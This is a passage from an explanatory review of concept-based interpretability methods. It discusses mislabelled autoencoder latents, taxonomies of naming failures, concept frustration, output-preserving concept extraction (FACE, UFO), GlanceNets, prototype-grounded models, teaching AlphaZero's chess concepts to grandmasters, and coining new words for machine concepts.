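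A latent can also respond consistently to one pattern while its label describes another. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined automatically labelled latents from published autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin".

Editing the latent confirmed that the model used it in this way. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with text about a coffin, but when they strongly suppressed the latent, it wrote "casket" instead. Because the latent affects the output, an explanation that lists it could be faithful, but a reader would see no connection between coffee and a funeral.

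A latent labelled "Morocco" similarly responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Another latent, with a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on text about photographic exposure. Suppressing this latent removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim that autoencoders find human concepts. But a better label would solve most of the problem for the "coff" latent, because people understand the idea of a word containing certain letters. To discover that the label needs correcting, someone has to test it on words such as "coffin".

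Some faulty labels are harder to fix. One latent was labeled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself and active after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Another was labeled as being about climate change but was active on 97% of all words and word fragments.

Labels also failed to distinguish similar latents. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each latent, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label particularly well and measured how active all five latents were on them. The intended latent was the most active on only two of the five sets of terms. Readers of an explanation therefore can't infer much from the difference between "coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance".

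Ronge and colleagues don't claim that these examples are representative. They also found latents whose labels fitted well, such as one for coffee in layer 18. It was active on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

### Where automated naming goes wrong

*DECODE* gives a broader picture of how often labels fail and why. Kim, Lee and colleagues took all 16,384 latents of one autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and collected three descriptions of each, written by different language models. Three experts then worked separately through a sample. They sorted latents into five categories:

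- **Well explained:** the descriptions match the examples that activate the latent.
- **Missed syntax:** the descriptions overlook a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared prefix.
- **Missed context:** the descriptions overlook a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the examples have no recognisable pattern.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two latents divide one concept arbitrarily, as with "sta" and "state".

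Missed syntax and missed context occur when a description leaves out a pattern that the latent follows. No description could fix noisy activation or incoherent splitting, because these are faults in the latents themselves.

Each expert assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this estimate, 45–51% of the latents were well explained, 43–46% were noisy and only 5–9% had a naming failure. Incoherent splitting affected fewer than 60 latents for each expert, but the experts looked for it only in pairs of latents with fairly similar directions.

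The exact percentages are uncertain. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, later assessed more carefully the 233 latents that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The experts' labels agreed moderately well with this assessment, with F1 scores of 0.60–0.65 averaged over the categories, but the classifier's extensions scored only 0.23–0.29. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the classifier. Among the latents the experts judged by hand, failures of the latents outnumbered naming failures by at least four to one for each expert, though these latents were not a random sample because the system deliberately selected informative and ambiguous cases.

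Automated scores missed most of the noisy latents. When Kim, Lee and colleagues categorised latents using the scores alone, they identified only 10% of the noisy ones and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts, including the extensions of their judgements, identified 67–87%. Anyone who uses the scores to decide which latents to show readers will therefore include many that have no clear meaning.

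A different language model or a better prompt might correct a missed prefix, but neither would help when a latent's examples have no common meaning. Some "noisy" latents may also follow a real pattern for which the experts had no concept. Each latent came with only 20 example passages, which may have been too few for the experts or the language models to recognise such a pattern.

### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

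In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for missing concepts by checking whether the known ones relate to each other as expected. Their example is a person who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. This person expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who dives deep into the ocean can get closer to both. Depth, which the person has no concept for, disturbs the expected relation between the two distances.

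Parisini and colleagues turn this into a test of signs. They take the directions of two known concepts, a and b, from a bottleneck model, and the direction of a latent, j, from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. They compute a similarity s between −1 and 1 for each pair. The three are "frustrated" if

sign of s(a, b) ≠ sign of s(a, j) × s(b, j).

In the example, the distances to the two poles oppose each other, so s(a, b) is negative. Greater depth shortens both distances, so depth has a negative similarity with each. The product of these two similarities is positive, so its sign differs from that of s(a, b). If the similarities are −0.5 and −0.4, the strength of the frustration is their product, 0.2. For each pair of known concepts, the measure uses the latent that produces the strongest frustration, and the overall score is the average over all pairs.

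The result depends on how one measures similarity. The usual geometric measure, cosine similarity, treats all differences in the activations alike. Parisini and colleagues prefer a measure that counts only the differences that matter for the task. They train a small classifier on the activations and examine inputs for which its prediction is uncertain. They treat two directions as similar if small steps along them tend to push the classifier's output the same way, and as opposed if the steps tend to push it opposite ways.

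This measure works only if a direction's effect on the classifier's output varies between inputs. If each direction always had the same effect, as in a purely linear classifier, every similarity would be exactly 1 or −1, and the signs could never disagree. The test would then show no frustration, regardless of which concepts were missing.

Parisini and colleagues simulated the example 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one. The task was to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance, using only the two known concepts. Depth shortens the distances to both poles on the round Earth but does not affect them on the flat one. The task-based score was significantly higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054), but the ordinary geometric score did not differ significantly (p = 0.118).

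Depth was missing from the vocabulary in both worlds, so the score detects only those missing concepts that disturb the relations between known ones. Signs can also disagree without there being a mistake. The shares of a budget spent on housing, food and travel can all be negatively correlated, since spending more on one leaves less for the others. These shares would count as frustrated, although nothing about them is contradictory. A high score is a reason to look for a missing concept, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

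A larger simulation used 600 artificial datasets to test how a missing concept affects a bottleneck model. In some datasets, the missing concept's correlations with the known concepts reinforced the relations among the known concepts, and in others they opposed those relations. In the opposing datasets, the bottleneck model predicted both the label and the known concepts less accurately, and the correlations among its predicted concepts were further from the true ones. An unrestricted classifier did equally well on both kinds of dataset, so the task itself was not harder.

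Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that any model could reach from the known concepts alone in such data:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √((T1 + 2·T2 + T3) / (T4 + σ²)).

T1 is the useful signal in the known concepts, T3 is the part of the missing concept's signal that can be inferred from them, T4 is the part that can't, and σ² is the remaining noise. T2 is positive if the direct and indirect signals point the same way and negative if they conflict. For example, suppose T1 = 1, T3 = 0.25 and T4 + σ² = 1. The best possible accuracy is 79% if T2 is 0.25 and 73% if T2 is −0.25. Leaving out a concept can therefore interfere with the information in the known concepts, in addition to losing information from the missing one.

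The researchers then used two real datasets. The first contained 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. The second contained photographs of gulls and terns. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. For each dataset, the researchers trained one bottleneck model without the missing concept and one with it, and compared the frustration between the two known concepts.

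Adding the third concept significantly reduced the task-based score on both datasets (p = 0.0488), but not the ordinary geometric score. The learned versions of the first two concepts had changed, although their names and labels were the same. The evidence is thin because each comparison used only ten overlapping splits of the data, and the p-value was barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. Parisini and colleagues had also chosen the concepts because they already knew the third was related to the others in this way. The experiments show that supplying a known missing concept can reduce the mismatch, but they don't test whether the score can help someone find a concept nobody has thought of.

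## What to change when an explanation fails one of the tests

When an explanation fails a test, researchers can change how the explainer extracts concepts, retrain the network, or teach the reader new concepts. Changing the extraction usually takes the least effort and leaves the network as it was. Retraining gives more control over the concepts but produces a different network. Teaching the reader also leaves the network unchanged but takes the reader's time.

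Renaming is sometimes enough, as with the "coffee" latent that responded to "coffin". But it doesn't help if the extracted quantity mixes several things or plays no part in the output.

### Extracting concepts that preserve the output

ICE and CRAFT approximate a network's activations as closely as they can, without accounting for how the approximation affects the later layers. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took pictures that an image classifier had labelled correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximation and ran the final layer again. Only 40% of the pictures in the class "train" kept their correct label.

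FACE uses the same kind of factorisation but adds a penalty for changing the output. If A is the table of activations, W contains the concept directions and U contains the amount of each concept in each picture, FACE minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the network's probabilities for the original activations, and q is its probabilities for the approximation UWᵀ. The KL divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

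The zebra network shows the effect of such a penalty. Suppose a method must summarise m1 (savanna) and m2 (stripes) with a single concept. The closest approximation uses the direction (1, 1), with a total squared error of 5 over the 100 pictures. But it reconstructs both empty grassland and a zebra in a stable as (0.5, 0.5), so the ten exceptional pictures all score 1 instead of 0 or 2. If the method must get every score right, the best direction becomes (1, 0.9), and the amount of the concept in each picture equals m1. The squared error rises to 9.5, but the extracted concept is now the one the network uses.

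The penalty doesn't supply the right name, though, and someone who looks at examples could still call this concept "stripes".

The table shows results for one network, ResNet-34, on ImageNet. A high deletion score means accuracy falls quickly when the tester removes concepts in order of their stated importance.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
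| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

FACE had the lowest divergence and the highest deletion score on all three datasets and both networks that Bhusal and colleagues tested. Because of the penalty, it always approximated the activations less closely than ICE did.

A low KL divergence limits how far the probabilities can move. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability error that SURF uses is at most √(KL/2). An average divergence of 0.220 therefore still allows an average error of up to 0.33. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the researchers sorted into only four classes, the divergence was 0.021, so the limit is 0.10.

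The right penalty strength, λ, also varies by dataset. On ImageNet, a λ of 0.00001 already helped, but values of 1,000 or more sharply reduced faithfulness. On CelebA, faithfulness kept improving up to about 100,000. Anyone who uses FACE on new data therefore has to tune λ again.

The penalty doesn't cover the importances, which are Sobol indices, as in CRAFT, so the explanation still needs a test such as SURF.

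Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept covered hair, while FACE's covered facial features, and they conclude that the network relies on the face. They may be right, but the deletion scores for this network on CelebA were close (0.635 for FACE and 0.604 for CRAFT), so the scores give little reason to prefer FACE's explanation.

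### Weighing the output against the labels

UFO, the 2023 method by Ramaswamy and colleagues, puts both maps into one objective:

λ₁ × (mismatch with the network's output) + λ₂ × (mismatch with the human labels).

Several older methods are special cases of this method. With λ₁ = 0, the method only fits quantities to the labels, as TCAV does to find its directions. With λ₂ = 0, the only objective is to reproduce the output.

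Improving one term can make the other worse. Suppose the zebra pictures again have labels only for stripes, and the method has to extract a single concept called "stripes". If λ₂ is large, it extracts m2, which represents stripes but doesn't affect the score. As λ₁ grows, the method adds more of m1 and the concept leaks information about savanna, until it reproduces every score but represents savanna instead of stripes.

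The conflict comes from the missing label for savanna. With that label, both mismatches could be minimized at once. So when a higher weight on one term makes the other worse, it is worth looking for a missing concept before accepting a compromise.

Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the ratio of the weights that best reproduced the network's decisions on held-out pictures. Choosing it this way favours agreement with the network, so it can't prevent the drift in the example. They also varied whether the explanation had to match all the network's scores or only its top class, and whether it used yes-or-no labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers for the concepts.

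The chosen concepts changed a great deal. With yes-or-no labels, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against the class) and pillow when the explanation had to match all the scores. When it had to match only the top class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. When the labels were unrestricted numbers and the explanation had to match all the scores, they were wardrobe, pitcher and flag.

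For individual scene classes, two explanations typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts. Explanations may differ between encodings partly because the researchers selected the candidate concepts separately for each encoding. That can't explain the change from "bed" to "cap", where the encoding was the same. Anyone who presents such an explanation should therefore say which outputs it was fitted to.

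### How many labels an explainer needs

Better extraction may not be practical if the network stores concepts in a complicated way. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose activations encode ℓ yes-or-no concepts without losing information. Matching the activations to the human concepts can take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the code is arbitrary, but about ℓ are enough if the activations are already aligned with the concepts.

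Ten concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. An arbitrary code gives each combination its own pattern of activations, unrelated to the others. Someone who has seen the patterns for 1,000 combinations still can't tell which patterns belong to the remaining 24. In an aligned network, each quantity follows one concept, so ten changes, one per concept, are enough to show which quantity belongs to which concept.

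This is a worst case, and many misaligned codes are much easier. If the activations are linear mixtures of the concepts, like k1 and k2 in the zebra network, and there is no noise, ℓ + 1 well-chosen examples are enough to work out the mixture. For ten concepts, that is 11 examples instead of 1,024. So the argument for changing the network is strongest when simple probes fail.

### GlanceNets

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) designed a concept bottleneck model whose training is meant to produce alignment. It contains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Some of these numbers represent the concepts, and the final classifier uses only those. The others help to rebuild the picture, so the concepts don't have to describe everything in it. Training also uses concept labels for some pictures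 and a penalty meant to make different numbers capture different factors.

The researchers compared GlanceNets with ordinary bottleneck models on three image datasets, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training examples. GlanceNets were better aligned, as measured by linear DCI, in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14.

Better alignment on familiar pictures did not prevent leakage on unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, the models learned the concepts "4" and "5" from handwritten digits and were then given only other digits. An ordinary bottleneck model's concepts could still be used to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a leakage of 28% on the scale used here.

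Leakage in GlanceNets was about 30% without a step that rejects unfamiliar pictures, and only 2% with it. The step measures how well the network can rebuild a picture and how far the network's numbers for that picture lie from those typical of each class. It rejected about 85% of the test digits, and the researchers gave these a random answer. Rejection therefore keeps users from relying on the leaky values but doesn't remove the extra information from the concepts.

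Rejection also excludes some ordinary inputs, since the researchers set its thresholds to accept about 95% of the training pictures. In later work, Marconato and colleagues note two further limitations: GlanceNets need a moderate number of concept labels, and they are designed to match the factors that generated the pictures, which may differ from a particular reader's concepts.

### Concepts that come with pictures

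Accurate concept labels don't tell a user what a bottleneck model has learned to recognise. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, make this easier to inspect by tying every concept to stored pictures, called prototypes. The model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the input into parts, such as the hair and lips in a portrait.
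2. The model compares each part with its prototypes and estimates which one it most resembles.
3. Each part receives the concepts of the matching prototype, such as "blond hair" and "bangs".
4. A classifier computes the answer from these concepts, rounded to yes or no.

A user can review a table that lists each prototype beside its concepts. If a picture of a 1 has the concept "5", the user can correct the entry or delete the prototype. To keep hidden information out of the prototypes, the model turns each one into an image and reads that image back in. Halfway through training, it also replaces the prototypes with real image parts.

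The table compares these models with ordinary bottleneck models. Each cell gives concept accuracy followed by task accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | Prototype-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2% / 99.6% | 99.2% / 99.7% |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3% / 84.0% | 78.5% / 83.0% |
| Birds | 89.9% / 63.6% | 90.0% / 63.4% |

To test the corrections, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s during training. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled digits from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting the prototypes' concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. But these errors were obvious, and the researchers did not test whether ordinary users would find subtler ones.

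Inspecting the prototypes also takes time. The digit model had 30 prototypes, the face model 120 and the bird model 350. Fewer prototypes would be easier to check but can reduce accuracy.

The table also cannot show everything about a concept's meaning because, as in part-prototype networks, the model's measure of similarity may differ from a person's. The bird model is even harder to check because it used whole pictures instead of parts and received them as activations from another network. Tests with pictures near a concept's boundary are still needed.

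### A new model does not explain the old one

Suppose the hospital replaces its network, which relied on arrival by ambulance, with a bottleneck model that uses fever. The new model's explanations may be faithful and aligned, but they don't show why the old network marked a patient as urgent last year. If that patient asks for a reason, the hospital still has to examine the old network.

The same applies if the two models are equally accurate or usually give the same answer, since they can do so for different reasons. Retraining is a good choice when the organisation can deploy the new model, but it can't repair an explanation of decisions that another model has already made.

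### Teaching people a network's concepts

Sometimes the network uses a concept that the reader doesn't have. Better labels can't help then, but the reader may be able to learn the concept. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without human games and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of its concepts to four of the world's best chess players.

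To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones and searched for a concept direction **v** that separated them:

**v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻.

Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations for corresponding positions in the preferred and weaker continuations. For concepts that a plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

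They then kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. Requiring such a student removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped 27.1% of the concepts left after this stage, because directions from AlphaZero's own games did not consistently describe them better than directions from human games.

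Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received names for the concepts. In one puzzle, most players would keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
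| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a total gain of 11 puzzles, distributed this way, implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The evidence for learning is therefore weaker than they report.

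The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for surprising moves in general, but they think this is less likely with such experienced players. They call the study a proof of concept.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one player apparently failed to learn: valuing space and active pieces above material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards. The researchers suggest that people prioritize these considerations differently than AlphaZero does and might need more examples.

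The earlier version also includes a check for faithfulness. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the directions of known strategic concepts, it solved more of the puzzles that required those concepts. This supports the method for finding directions, but the researchers tested it on concepts that people had already labelled, not the new ones the grandmasters studied.

### New words for machine concepts

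People who have learned a concept from examples still need a way to refer to it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words. A useful word must be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to tell people something.

One argument for coining new words is that familiar ones can make readers think they understand a neuron better than they do. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind readers that what the neuron tracks may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified yet.

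A longer description in ordinary words could also work. For example, "words containing *coff*" accurately describes the mislabelled latent. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions may always be possible but argue that they become too cumbersome for regular use, as if people had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". In response to the objection that the gap will close as models improve, they argue that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen it. AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans give some support to this.

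They also tried the idea on a language model by adding new words to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One word made the model follow instructions about length, and another made its answers more varied. Both words teach human concepts to the model. A reader of explanations needs to learn the model's concepts instead, as with a third word that stands for the model's own standard of a good response.

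A new word won't mislead readers the way a familiar one can, but they have to learn what it means. They need examples that show where the concept applies and where it doesn't, followed by a test on new cases. Teaching a new word makes more sense for a doctor who will use a system every day than for a patient who will see one explanation.

### What to report

The table assumes that the tests used suitable inputs and the intended readers.

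| Faithful? | Aligned? | What to report to the user | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The named concepts and their contributions, with the inputs and readers that the tests covered | Nothing, but repeat the tests if the network, inputs or readers change |
| No | Yes | That the concept is present in the input, but not that it is a reason for the output | The extraction or the set of candidate concepts |
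| Yes | No | The concept's measured effect, under a neutral name such as "concept 7", with examples and exceptions | The name first, then the extraction, the network or the reader's vocabulary |
| No | No | The output alone, with a statement that there is no reliable explanation | The extraction, or the network if better extraction fails |
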